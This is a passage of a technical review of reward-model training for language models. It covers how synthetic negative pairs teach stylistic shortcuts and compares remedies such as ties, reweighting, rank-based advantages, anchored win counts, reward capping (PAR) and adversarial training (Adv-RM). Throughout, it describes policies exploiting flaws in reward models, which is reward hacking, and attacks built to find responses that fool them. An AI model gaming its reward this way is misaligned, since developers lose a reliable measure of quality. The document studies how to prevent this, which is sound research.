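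The risk of teaching shortcuts depends on how the pairs are made. ALMoST always ranks its largest model first, so that model's style predicts the label. RRM's borrowed answers win under their own prompts and lose under others, so their text alone doesn't predict the label. CROME's edits improve some answers and damage others, so the presence of an edit is a weaker clue to the label.

### The warning from image-and-text models

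ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model that interprets images and text, warns that preference data with deliberately inserted errors "often fails to generalize effectively". It attributes this to the reward model learning the pattern that separates edited responses from originals. The report supports the warning with three citations but no experiment of its own.

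In one of the three, a 2024 study of alignment in multimodal models, Amirloo and colleagues built reward models from public preference datasets. Another introduced FeedQuill, a way of making preference pairs for image captions. ByteDance Seed used FeedQuill for its captioning data, so it evidently doesn't object to synthetic pairs in general.

The third, *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), tests the mechanism directly. The researchers trained reward models on three datasets of questions about images. In one of them, POVID, the bad answers are good answers with hallucinations inserted, such as objects that aren't in the picture. The researchers then removed the images from both training and testing.

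| Dataset | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| POVID | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 85.5% |

Nobody can reliably tell whether a description fits a picture without seeing the picture, so the reward model trained on POVID must have used something in the text to identify the edited answers. The edited answer was usually longer, but length explains only part of the result, because the text-only models were only slightly less accurate on test pairs balanced for length. Li and colleagues suggest a subtler clue, that inserted hallucinations often add descriptive detail the question didn't ask for.

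The shortcut failed on other data. Across the three reward models, accuracy averaged 91.4% on the dataset each was trained on and 68.1% on the other two. The one trained on POVID fell from 100.0% to 47.8% in one of these tests, slightly worse than guessing. The datasets also differ in their failures and in how they were labelled, so this drop doesn't measure the shortcut alone. Li and colleagues also split each unfamiliar test set by whether the text-only model ranked the pair correctly. The ordinary reward models, which received the images, were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong than on those it got right. Some of that gap would appear anyway, since a pair that misleads one model may be hard or mislabelled.

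The table also shows that shortcuts can arise without inserted errors. In VLFeedback, a proprietary model judged complete responses, and text alone still gave 85.4%. POVID is the extreme case because a single procedure generated every rejected response.

ByteDance Seed's reward model may be especially prone to this problem. It takes both responses as input and predicts the winner, so it can compare an edited answer with its original word by word. Li and colleagues' reward models score one response at a time, so POVID's trace must be visible in a single answer.

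ByteDance Seed samples several responses to a prompt with a known answer instead of creating them by editing, so they contain no traces of editing. It ranks correct, well-formatted responses first, then wrong ones with the right format, then wrong ones without it. However, the reward model only has to recognise a correct answer when comparing the top two levels, because it can rank the other two pairings by format alone.

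### Too easy, too uniform, too many

A reward model can learn very little from a negative, even one with no trace of how it was generated. If the negative is obviously bad, the reward gap between the two responses widens quickly and the gradient shrinks, just as it does when the model learns a shortcut. The gradient shrinks more slowly on harder pairs, but their labels are more often wrong.

In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how to combine easy and hard preference pairs. For easy pairs, they prompted a model to write one deliberately good and one deliberately bad response. For hard pairs, they sampled two ordinary responses and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model choose the better one. They also made "bridging" pairs of intermediate difficulty, in which an ordinary response beats a deliberately bad one or loses to a deliberately good one. The full method trains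 the reward model on easy pairs, then both kinds of bridging pair, then hard pairs. Every method they compared used the same total number of pairs.

They trained policies with PPO against each reward model and had GPT-4o compare the policies' responses with the starting model's. The table gives the policies' win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Data for the reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarization |
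|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs only | 85% | 88% | 81% |
| Ordinary pairs only | 88% | 90% | 85% |
| Easy and ordinary, shifting gradually to ordinary | 86% | 91% | 88% |
| All three kinds, hardest first | 80% | 82% | 81% |
| All three kinds, stages in random order | 86% | 87% | 85% |
| All three kinds, easiest first | 93% | 95% | 92% |

Easy pairs alone did worse than ordinary pairs. Adding easy and bridging pairs in random order was no better than using ordinary pairs alone, so the benefit depended on the order. But the mixture itself may also help. When the researchers instead sorted pairs by the reward model's current score gap, win rates were 89%, 91% and 90% with ordinary pairs and 91%, 93% and 95% with the mixture.

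A stylistic trace in the deliberately bad responses would explain the poor result for the reverse order. The reward model trains on these responses last and may distinguish them by their style, with no ordinary pairs afterwards to correct it. But Lin and colleagues measured win rates, not what the reward model relied on, so the result fits their explanation equally well, that hard and noisy pairs are a bad place to start training.

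The researchers also tried an anchored version, in which the model first wrote an ordinary response and then, given that response, wrote a better one and a worse one. This made the intended order more reliable, and the method came second in five of six comparisons across two model sizes. It did worse than the bridging method every time, which they attribute to its less varied responses.

Without an anchor, responses don't always follow the intended order. GPT-4o disagreed with that order in 11 to 15% of bridging pairs from a 2-billion-parameter model, 4 to 9% from an 8-billion-parameter model and 1 to 3% from a 32-billion-parameter model. Larger models more reliably follow an instruction to write badly, but this may also make their bad responses easier to spot.

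There is less evidence about how many synthetic negatives to add. Each added negative from the same procedure raises the score a model can reach using only the traces that procedure leaves, and reduces the ordinary pairs' influence on training. Adv-RM, a method that finds negatives by optimising against the reward model, performed worse when its developers added too many.

### Making winners and losers look alike

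The most direct remedy is to choose negatives that a reward model can't identify by style. For *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each prompt so that it was slightly off topic. The newer, stronger DeepSeek-V3-0324 answered the rewritten prompt to produce the bad response, and the older DeepSeek-V3 answered the original to produce the good one. The bad response is more polished but answers the wrong question, so a reward model that simply favours the stronger model's style ranks the pair wrongly.

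They also tried telling strong models to write subtly wrong answers, which is how answer D was made, and report that this did not work. They give no figures for either approach, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

This construction removes one shortcut but can create the opposite one. Suppose the stronger model's style wins 70% of ordinary pairs and loses all the synthetic ones. With equal numbers of each, it wins 35% overall, and a reward model that scores only style learns a penalty of $\log(0.35/0.65)=-0.62$. With two synthetic pairs for every five ordinary ones, the style wins half the time and the penalty disappears. The right proportion therefore depends on the strength of the original bias, which a developer would have to measure.

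Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, avoid the difference in style. For each question about an image, they pick one of six models at random and have it write all the candidate responses. GPT-5.2 scores the candidates against a reference answer, first together and then one at a time, and they keep only the pairs on which both sets of scores agree. If all the candidates are good, the same model answers again from a distorted image, so the worse response comes from a misperception and not from an instruction to write badly.

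They trained reward models on this data and on equal amounts of four public datasets. The table shows overall accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Public dataset | Pairs | Public data | *DT2IT-MRM* data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF | 50,000 | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| RLAIF-V | 83,000 | 73.2% | 78.5% |
| VLFeedback | 317,000 | 72.7% | 78.9% |
| MMPR v1.2 | 337,000 | 65.9% | 78.7% |

The most revealing comparison is with MM-RLHF, for which people ranked responses from a fixed set of models, and the better models often won. The reward model trained on it scored 94.7% on the same project's benchmark but 51.2%, close to guessing, on VL-RewardBench. Training on Zhang and colleagues' data gave 77.1% and 75.9%, respectively. This pattern is consistent with a shortcut based on each model's style, but it doesn't prove one. Zhang and colleagues' data also had a stronger judge with access to reference answers,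 and the researchers did not separately test the effect of using a single model.

When all the candidates are poor, a different, proprietary model is given the reference answer and writes the better response. This brings back the difference in style. Zhang and colleagues vary which model writes these responses, but the winner and loser still come from different sources.

### Correcting the reward model during training

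Other methods keep the pairs but change their weights. Li and colleagues train a text-only reward model alongside the main one and give more weight to pairs that the text-only model gets wrong. This raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%. Such a method needs some pairs on which the shortcut fails, and in POVID it fails on about one pair in 200.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, check directly whether a preference depends on surface features. Simple rules change the formatting, wordiness or tone of the winning response while keeping its content, and the reward model scores the new version. If the original gap is $m$ and the gap after a change is $m'$, the sensitivity $s$ of a pair is the average of $|m-m'|$ plus a penalty for changes that reverse the preference. The pair's weight in the Bradley–Terry loss is

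$$w=\max(0.1,\;1-s).$$

If removing the formatting shrinks a gap from 2 to 1.6, the pair gets a weight of 0.6.

Liu and colleagues trained reward models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on human preferences from HelpSteer3. On the hardest part of *RM-Bench*, where style favours the worse response, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger one. Guessing gives 50%, so the smaller model stopped favouring style but still could not tell which response in these pairs had better content. Its larger gain agrees with Wang and colleagues' observation that style influences smaller reward models more.

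Calculating the weights once, before training, lowered overall *RM-Bench* accuracy from 69.0% to 66.4%, while recalculating them throughout training raised it to 73.1%. A reward model can't be used to identify the pairs that teach a shortcut until it has begun to learn that shortcut.

As tested, DynaCF would probably miss the trace in a synthetic negative, because it alters only the winning response and the trace is in the losing one. Its formula also uses raw score differences, so doubling every score doubles $|m-m'|$ and lowers the weights, even though the reward model doesn't rely on style any more than before.

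### Ties that remove the trace

Ties like those in RRM and CROME can directly reduce the reward model's reliance on the trace. A developer could have the editing model reword answer A without adding an error, then label the reworded copy and the original as a tie. If they differ only in the trace, the score gap is $c$, and the tie's gradient on $c$ is $\sigma(c)-\tfrac12$, which grows as the reward model relies more on the trace. At $c=5$, the gradient from a synthetic negative pushes $c$ up with magnitude 0.007, while a tie's pushes it down with magnitude 0.493. Even a few ties can therefore counter a shortcut that thousands of negatives have taught. If the reward model can use only the trace, $c$ settles at 3.0 with one tie for every ten negatives and at 1.1 with equal numbers. At 1.1, the bracketed factor in the gradient on quality is 0.25, so the synthetic pairs can again teach something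 about quality.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) rank candidate ties by the gap between the two responses' scores and keep those with the largest gaps, because a tie whose responses already have equal scores has no effect. They prove that this is the best way to choose ties using only the scores, under a simplified model in which the irrelevant differences are normally distributed. The expected benefit of a tie with gap $m$ is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, at least while the ties have little total weight in training.

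The researchers tested the method on two tasks with known shortcuts, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO. In the first task, the model recommends one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determine the better choice, but seven irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, correlate with the better choice in the training data. In the second, the safe response to a prompt is always better and usually contains more emojis. The researchers made the ties by replacing the irrelevant hotel details or removing the emojis. In the final test, they reversed both correlations.

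Selecting 500 ties by score gap instead of at random raised accuracy from 74.6% to 92.1% on hotels and from 59.3% to 68.4% on emojis. The advantage shrank as the researchers selected more of the pool, so careful selection mainly reduces the number of ties needed for training.

Moya and colleagues could build perfect ties because they had inserted the shortcuts themselves. A developer who doesn't know what trace an editing model leaves has to assume that a harmless rewording leaves the same trace. The experiments also trained policies directly through DPO's implicit reward, without a separate language reward model.

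### How to expose a shortcut

A developer can first check for a trace with a classifier that sees single responses, without the prompt, and predicts which ones came from the synthetic procedure. If half the responses are synthetic, 50% accuracy would mean that the classifier found no trace. If the synthetic responses contain errors, though, a high score may only mean that the classifier is recognising the errors. The developer can rule this out by using harmless rewordings by the same editor as the synthetic responses, since these differ from the originals only in the trace.

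Hiding the prompt is enough to test whether off-topic negatives teach a shortcut. An answer about poached eggs is bad only when the question was about something else, so a reward model that can't see the question should have to guess. In *Nemotron-Cascade*'s pairs, any accuracy above 50% without the prompt would come from the difference between the two DeepSeek models or from some other trace in the responses. Li and colleagues used the same idea when they removed the images.

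A trace of editing does harm only if the reward model uses it, and the harmless rewordings can also be used to test for this. Suppose an editor makes answer D by adding an error to answer A, and the reward model scores D 3 points below A. If the model scores a correct rewording of A by the same editor 2.5 points below A, then most of D's penalty is for the editing and only half a point is for the error.

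The most demanding test holds out one method of producing negatives. The developer has several editors insert the same kinds of error into answers to similar prompts, trains the reward model on pairs of original and edited answers from all but one editor, and tests it on pairs from the one left out. Suppose a reward model trained without synthetic negatives ranks 70% of these pairs correctly, and adding them to training raises this to 98% on new pairs from the familiar editors. A score of 95% on the unfamiliar editor would mean that the model had mostly learned to find errors, while 71% would mean that it had learned to recognise the editors. Editors built on similar language models may leave similar traces, so the test set should also include mistakes that people or models made without being asked to.

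Li and colleagues' tests across datasets come close to this design, but they change the prompts and the kinds of failure as well as the procedure. Zhao and colleagues trained a judge model to reject contentless answers, and it passed a small version of the test by also rejecting contentless responses that weren't in its training data. But contentless responses all lack a solution, while two factual errors may share nothing except being false, so a reward model that has learned to detect one is less likely to recognise the other.

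## Whether richer data delays reward hacking in reinforcement learning

A policy can still exploit a reward model that passes all of these tests. Richer data could raise the peak in true quality seen in the gold-reward experiment, or delay the decline after it. The size of either effect would depend partly on the training algorithm, since some algorithms discard the information that richer labels add.

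### What policy training does with a score

Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them 4, 3, 2 and −1. Best-of-$n$ sampling picks the first because it has the highest score, regardless of the margin.

GRPO turns each score $r_i$ into an advantage, which sets how strongly a training step raises or lowers the probability of that response:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{s}$$

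Here $\mu$ is the group's mean, 2, and $s$ is its standard deviation, 1.87. If every score changes to $ar_i+b$, with $a$ positive, the mean becomes $a\mu+b$ and the standard deviation becomes $as$, so both constants cancel. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof and reports that two linear rescalings of the reward left GRPO's training curves almost unchanged.

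With a fixed KL penalty, the scale of the scores does matter, because doubling them has the same effect as halving the coefficient $\beta$. The last two columns below are calculated with $\beta=1$, assuming that the four responses are the only possible ones and start out equally likely.

| Score | GRPO advantage | Share of probability with a KL penalty | Share after doubling the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
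| 4 | 1.07 | 66% | 87% |
| 3 | 0.53 | 24% | 12% |
| 2 | 0 | 9% | 2% |
| −1 | −1.60 | 0.4% | 0.004% |

GRPO usually has its own KL penalty, but it weighs that penalty against the normalised advantages, so the original scale of the scores still has no effect.

GRPO limits what richer labels can achieve. Quality levels give scores a common zero, but GRPO subtracts it out. Strength labels make a difference under GRPO only if they change the relative spacing between responses to the same prompt. A loss that stretches every gap by the same factor, as a large margin might, has no effect under GRPO, though it would make PPO with a fixed penalty more aggressive.

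A developer might prefer to use the levels themselves as the policy's rewards. For example, a response could earn 3 (good) if it scores above 2.5, 1 (bad) if it scores below 0, and 2 (normal) otherwise. The four responses would then earn 3, 3, 2 and 1, with advantages of 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51, so training would no longer distinguish the best response from the second best.

Rounding loses more information as the policy improves. Suppose the policy later writes four responses that score 5, 4.5, 4 and 3. Unrounded, they have advantages of 1.18, 0.51, −0.17 and −1.52. Rounded, all four count as good, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If 80% of a policy's responses are good, about 17% of groups of eight will tie in this way. If 95% are good, about 66% will.

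Ties can be useful. If the differences among good responses' scores are mostly the reward model's mistakes, rounding those scores to the same value keeps the policy from learning from the mistakes. But a single rating error can break the tie. If the reward model correctly rates three of four good responses as good but rates the fourth as normal, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had been rated bad.

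### Training on ranks alone

If the size of a score gap is unreliable, the policy could ignore it. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, replace GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced ranks. In a group of $G$ responses, the one in place $\rho$ gets

$$A=2-\frac{4(\rho-1)}{G-1},$$

so the four responses above get 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2 whatever their scores. Their argument is that reward models learn from comparisons and should be trusted only to compare.

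Three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, were trained on rankings for summarization and chat, using groups of eight responses and existing reward models. GPT-5 compared their responses with those of GRPO policies trained for the same number of steps. The rank-trained policies won between 46% and 62% of comparisons at individual checkpoints, and an average of 54% at the end of training. They also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps.

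Some of this speed has nothing to do with ranks. Evenly spaced advantages between −2 and 2 are larger than GRPO's, and Choi and colleagues calculate that they raise the random part of the squared gradient by a factor of

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)},$$

which is 1.71 for groups of eight. The policy takes bigger steps and drifts from its starting point faster, much as it would with a higher learning rate. A more telling comparison sets the rank-trained policy, at the step where it first matched GRPO's best validation reward, against the final GRPO policy. There the win rate was only 50% to 53%. For a given reward-model score, then, the two methods gave responses of about the same quality, and nothing here suggests that ranks make hacking less likely. The results do show that a policy can do without the score sizes of an ordinary reward model at little cost, which is awkward for anyone who hopes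 to improve policies by teaching reward models better sizes.

### Counting wins against anchors

Ranking information can also enter through the reward itself. Some reward models generate text instead of a score. They read two responses and write which is better, often after some reasoning. When developers use one in reinforcement learning, the reward is usually the probability it gives to the word that names the winner. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that after the model has reasoned to a verdict, this probability is close to 1. In a related model that labels one response at a time, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, so they barely distinguish a slightly better response from a much better one.

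RRC counts wins instead. In the first version, every response in the group meets every other, and its reward is proportional to the number it beats. In the second, each response meets a fixed set of $n$ anchor responses $a_1,\dots,a_n$ to the same prompt, written in advance by a reference policy:

$$r(x,y)=\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,y\succ a_k\,]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the response wins and 0 if it loses, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, which GRPO cancels. The anchors stay the same throughout training. If the current policy wrote them, they would improve along with it, and the reward for an unchanged response would fall.

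If the judgements are consistent, comparing eight responses with each other gives them 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins. This is close to training on ranks, since even two responses of nearly equal quality end up a full win apart. When responses are instead compared with anchors from the reference policy, two of nearly equal quality will probably beat the same anchors and tie, while two with six anchors between them end up six wins apart. The difference in wins therefore gives some measure of the quality gap, based on how many of the reference policy's responses fall within it.

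Wang and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using GRPO and reward models of the same size built from HelpSteer3.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Generative, probability of the verdict | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Generative, wins within the group | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Generative, wins against eight anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 |

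Counting wins worked clearly better than using probabilities. In a control experiment with a smaller reward model, the probability method still did worse when given as many judgements as RRC, so extra computation doesn't explain the difference. The smaller advantage of counting wins against anchors rather than within the group is harder to interpret, because anchors also add comparisons. With eight responses and eight anchors, there are 64 comparisons per prompt, but only 28 within the group.

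For every run, the researchers kept the checkpoint that did best on a validation set, as judged by GPT-4o. This is sensible, but it leaves out whatever happened after the peak, so the experiment can't show whether any of these rewards delays hacking. Anchored rewards also share a weakness with tiers: once the policy beats all eight anchors nearly every time, its responses tie and the signal disappears.

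### Splitting a rating into thresholds

Many developers already have tiers, because they ask a language model to rate each response from 1 to 10. These ratings can be unstable. In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model rate eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, 16 times over. The median consistency was 0.61, on a scale where 1 means the model ranked the eight responses identically every time and 0 means no consistency. They had hoped for at least 0.9.

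Under GRPO, an unstable rating distorts the advantage of every response in the group. Suppose four responses deserve 8, 8, 7 and 7, but the last one gets a 1 by mistake. The error lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation, so the third response, which training should discourage, gets a positive advantage.

ODRPO replaces the rating with a series of yes-or-no questions. For each level $k$, it records whether the response reached that level, normalises the answers within the group, and adds up the results with weights $w_k$:

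$$A_i=\sum_{k}w_k\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[r_i\ge k]-\mu_k}{s_k}$$

Patel and colleagues argue that splitting a rating into thresholds confines an error to a few of them. The example suggests that splitting alone isn't enough. A 7 misrated as a 1 fails six thresholds it should have passed, and with equal weights the advantages hardly change. Part of the trouble is the division by $s_k$, which is small when nearly every response passes, so an isolated failure counts heavily. ODRPO counteracts this with weights that are largest where about half the group passes and that rise with the level. In the better of two versions, the weights also shrink for thresholds below the group's median. The table rescales every column to the same spread.

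| Rating | GRPO without the error | GRPO | Thresholds, equal weights | Thresholds, median weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 7 | −1.00 | 0.34 | 0.37 | −0.07 |
| 1 (should be 7) | −1.00 | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.61 |

The weighting removes the undeserved encouragement for the third response, though it doesn't restore the full penalty.

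ODRPO raised the average score across three benchmarks by 0.6 to 1.5 points in all eight comparisons, which covered two small Qwen policies, two training algorithms and two weightings. The median weighting always had the higher average of the two. However, accuracy on following exact instructions fell in three of the eight comparisons.

It isn't clear that resistance to noise is responsible. Patel and colleagues also tried to reduce noise by rating each response 16 times and taking the most common rating. With the algorithm MaxRL, which divides by the mean instead of the standard deviation, this raised the win rate from 53.2% to 54.6%. ODRPO with the median weighting reached 57.2% with a single rating per response. If noise were the main obstacle, repeated ratings should have closed more of that gap. The extra weight on high thresholds may have helped for other reasons, for instance by continuing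 to reward improvement from an 8 to a 9.

### Capping the reward

Fu and colleagues went after reward hacking more directly, without touching the reward model or its data. They noticed that PPO training tended to go wrong once the reward-model score passed a certain level, about 6 in their main experiment. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the policy's score $r$ with the scores $r_1,\dots,r_M$ of $M$ responses from the starting model:

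$$r_{\text{PAR}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma(r-r_m)$$

By the Bradley–Terry formula, PAR's reward is the share of the reference responses that the new one should beat, so PAR is a smooth version of counting wins against them. The reward can never exceed 1. With one reference response, going from level with it to one point ahead adds 0.23 to the reward, while going from six points ahead to seven adds 0.0016. The policy therefore gains almost nothing by raising scores that are already high, where the reward model is least trustworthy.

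DeepSeek-V3 compared the responses of a trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with those of the starting model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates, first after a full pass through the prompts and then at the checkpoint that did best on a separate test set.

| Reward for PPO | End of training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| ODIN, which corrects for length | 0.0% | 69.0% |
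| Logarithm of a sigmoid, unbounded below | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Five reward models with averaged weights | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The second column varies greatly, and the third hardly varies at all. Every method found a policy of about the same quality, but only some kept it. PAR held up even during a second pass through the prompts, when the two runners-up declined. Fu and colleagues say that PAR doesn't raise peak performance, but gives developers a longer period in which they can safely stop training.

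A cap requires one extra response per prompt and no new labels, and in this experiment a single reference response worked about as well as ten. To improve on this result, richer data would have to delay the decline by more than the cap does, or raise the peak as well as delaying the decline.

The cap may not carry over to GRPO. If three responses are 7, 6 and 5 points ahead of the reference, PAR squeezes their rewards into a range of 0.006, but GRPO then divides by the standard deviation and spreads them out again. The advantages are 1.00, 0.36 and −1.37, compared with 1.22, 0 and −1.22 without PAR, so training still pushes hard towards the response at 7. In the GRPO experiment, PAR was only slightly better than the raw score, though it also had less to fix because none of the runs showed reward hacking. Fu and colleagues attribute the lack of hacking to the absence of a critic, the second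 network that PPO trains to predict rewards and that very large rewards can destabilise. One small model and one dataset are not enough to conclude that GRPO is safe.

### Training on the policy's own exploits

*Nemotron-Cascade*, RRM and the other methods for making synthetic negatives start from a person's guess about how a reward model will fail. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to find these failures. Its method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low.

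Let $R_1$ be the reward model under attack and $R_2$ a second one, trained in the same way with a different random seed or taken from elsewhere. Both have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacking policy's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)&\text{if }R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\[2pt]R_1(x,y)-C&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives the starting model on that prompt, and $C$ is large enough that the second case is always worse than the first. The weight $\lambda$ is around 10. A response that scores 1 with $R_1$ and −2 with $R_2$ therefore earns 21. A response that scores 3 and 2 earns −17 because both reward models rate it as good, even though their scores differ by one point.

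Adv-RM uses low scores from $R_2$ in place of human labels, which is safe only in extreme cases. In a controlled test with a gold reward model, the disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with true quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacking policy's responses. Adv-RM therefore keeps a response only if $R_1$ scores it above the threshold and the disagreement is at least 1.96 standard deviations above its usual level. In the controlled test, at least 93% of the attacks scored above average with the proxy and far below average with the gold model.

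The researchers made each surviving response the loser of a new pair, with an ordinary response that $R_1$ scored above average as the winner. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the human preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

They then trained 8-billion-parameter policies. On real preference data, with three different models as judges, policies trained against the Adv-RM reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary reward model. Averaging several reward models, with or without a penalty for disagreement, gave less stable training than Adv-RM. RRM, which its developers had tested only with DPO and best-of-$n$, was a strong competitor in reinforcement learning but also became unstable sooner than Adv-RM.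 In the controlled test, over three random seeds, the gold score peaked slightly higher with Adv-RM and then barely declined.

This would have been hard to see from benchmark scores. Adv-RM raised the score on the first *RewardBench* from 83.3% to 84.0%. Scores rose on difficult chat questions and reasoning but fell slightly on easy chat and safety.

A likely reason for the success is that the negatives came from a policy that was itself raising its score by reinforcement learning. The flaws that give them away are therefore closer to what a later policy will produce than errors inserted on request would be. The match isn't perfect, because the attacks are cruder failures than those of a policy trained against the ordinary proxy. When the researchers trained such a policy for three times the best number of steps, most of its responses were still decent, with small quirks such as too much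 formatting.

In Adv-RM, adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the attacks, and going beyond two rounds helped little. The method also misses any response that both reward models overrate. It takes 672 GPU-hours, three times the 224 of ordinary training, because each round trains another policy and another reward model. Adv-RM mainly delays the decline in quality, so a developer who could recognise the peak and stop there would get most of the benefit without it. But that requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which is often missing. The study didn't test a capped reward as a baseline, so it is unknown whether Adv-RM adds anything to PAR.

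### Training on altered text

A cheaper kind of adversarial training alters existing responses. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, study reward models alongside search engines' ranking models, on the grounds that both fail in the same way when a worse text outscores a better one. Their main rule is that a damaged copy of a response should not score higher than the original. If $\tilde y$ is the altered version of $y$, the added loss is

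$$w\,\max\big(0,\;r(x,\tilde y)-r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

A copy that gains half a point receives a penalty of $0.25w$, and one that loses points receives none. Unlike a tie, this penalty lets the reward model score an altered copy lower than the original, so it can't train the model to ignore style. The alterations include spelling errors, word substitutions chosen to raise the score, and unrelated sentences. Another method perturbs the network's internal representation of the words and trains the network to still rank the pair correctly.

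Training against one kind of alteration often gave little protection against another. For example, reward models trained on word substitutions were barely better than before at resisting inserted sentences. Tamber and colleagues therefore combined the methods, at a medium and a high strength, and trained 8-billion-parameter Llama policies against the resulting reward models. Gemini 3 Flash compared the policies on 1,774 prompts.

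| Reward model, against one without adversarial training | KL coefficient | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium strength | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| High strength | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| Medium strength | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| High strength | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |

All four differences are statistically significant but modest. Against the original Llama model, the policies from adversarially trained reward models won 55% to 58% of comparisons, and those from the ordinary reward model won 53% to 56%.

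The policies' drift from their starting point is consistent with this. The KL divergence per token tended to be highest with the ordinary reward model, lower with the medium-strength one and lowest with the high-strength one. The policies trained with the latter two were therefore slightly better while staying closer to where they started, as one would expect if less of their change came from exploiting the reward model. A flatter reward could also reduce drift, but the researchers standardised the rewards before and during training, which makes that explanation less likely. However, they didn't measure quality throughout training, so the experiment shows a better policy at the end but doesn't show that hacking would have begun later.

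Strength labels gave the HelpSteer3 pairs weights of 1, 2 or 3, according to how strongly annotators preferred the winning response. Every reward model in the comparison used these weights, so they can't explain the difference.

### Whether accuracy predicts the policy

Several of these studies measured reward models' accuracy and also trained policies against them, and accuracy often did not predict the results of training. The high-strength reward model in Tamber and colleagues' experiment had a higher loss on held-out preference pairs than the ordinary one, yet it produced better policies. Adv-RM gained less than a point on *RewardBench* but at least doubled the length of stable training. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that generative reward models were much better than ordinary ones at ranking the responses in *RM-Bench* and another benchmark, but nearly lost this advantage in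 reinforcement learning when rewards were taken from probabilities. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the policy scored 30.5 on AlpacaEval 2 when trained with the ordinary model and 31.4 with the generative one.

PAR reports the most extreme case. PPO was run with the same reward model, about 70% accurate on held-out pairs, and the only difference was whether the model's score was capped before being used to train the policy. The final win rate was 0.1% without the cap and 70.8% with it, so no measure of the reward model's accuracy could have predicted both results.

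One reason for the mismatch is that accuracy is an average over many pairs, while optimization favors the highest-scoring responses, even if they are rare. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to one bad response in every 1,000 that the starting model writes. On random pairs, this flaw lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-10 sampling picks such a response about 1% of the time, but best-of-1,000 picks one about 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can exploit the flaw further because it makes such responses more common once they appear in training.

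Neither accuracy nor best-of-$n$ depends on the size of the gaps between reward scores. That may be why *RewardBench 2* predicts best-of-$n$ results better than it predicts PPO results. Accuracy still matters for weak reward models, since one that ranks responses at random gives the policy no useful signal. But most richer labels have raised benchmark scores by at most one or two points, and among reward models that are already good, a difference that small reveals very little about the resulting policy.

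### Where the evidence comes from

The table sorts the main experiments by the kind of data tested and the most demanding test used. Most of the evidence on strength labels comes from benchmarks, and the reinforcement learning evidence on strength and rankings comes from simulated robots and driving. Only two of the language-model studies, Fang and colleagues' work on anchor labels and Adv-RM, changed the training data and also tracked a quality measure throughout policy training.

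| Kind of data | Benchmarks or held-out pairs only | Best-of-$n$ or DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of preference | Llama 2's margins; *HelpSteer2-Preference*; *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*; Afsharrad and colleagues | Whitfill and Slocum | *ResponseRank* (simulated control tasks) |
| Quality levels | OPRM | *WildReward* | Fang and colleagues; *RoboReward* (robots) |
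| Rankings | None | None | LiRE; Katkuri and colleagues (both simulated robots) |
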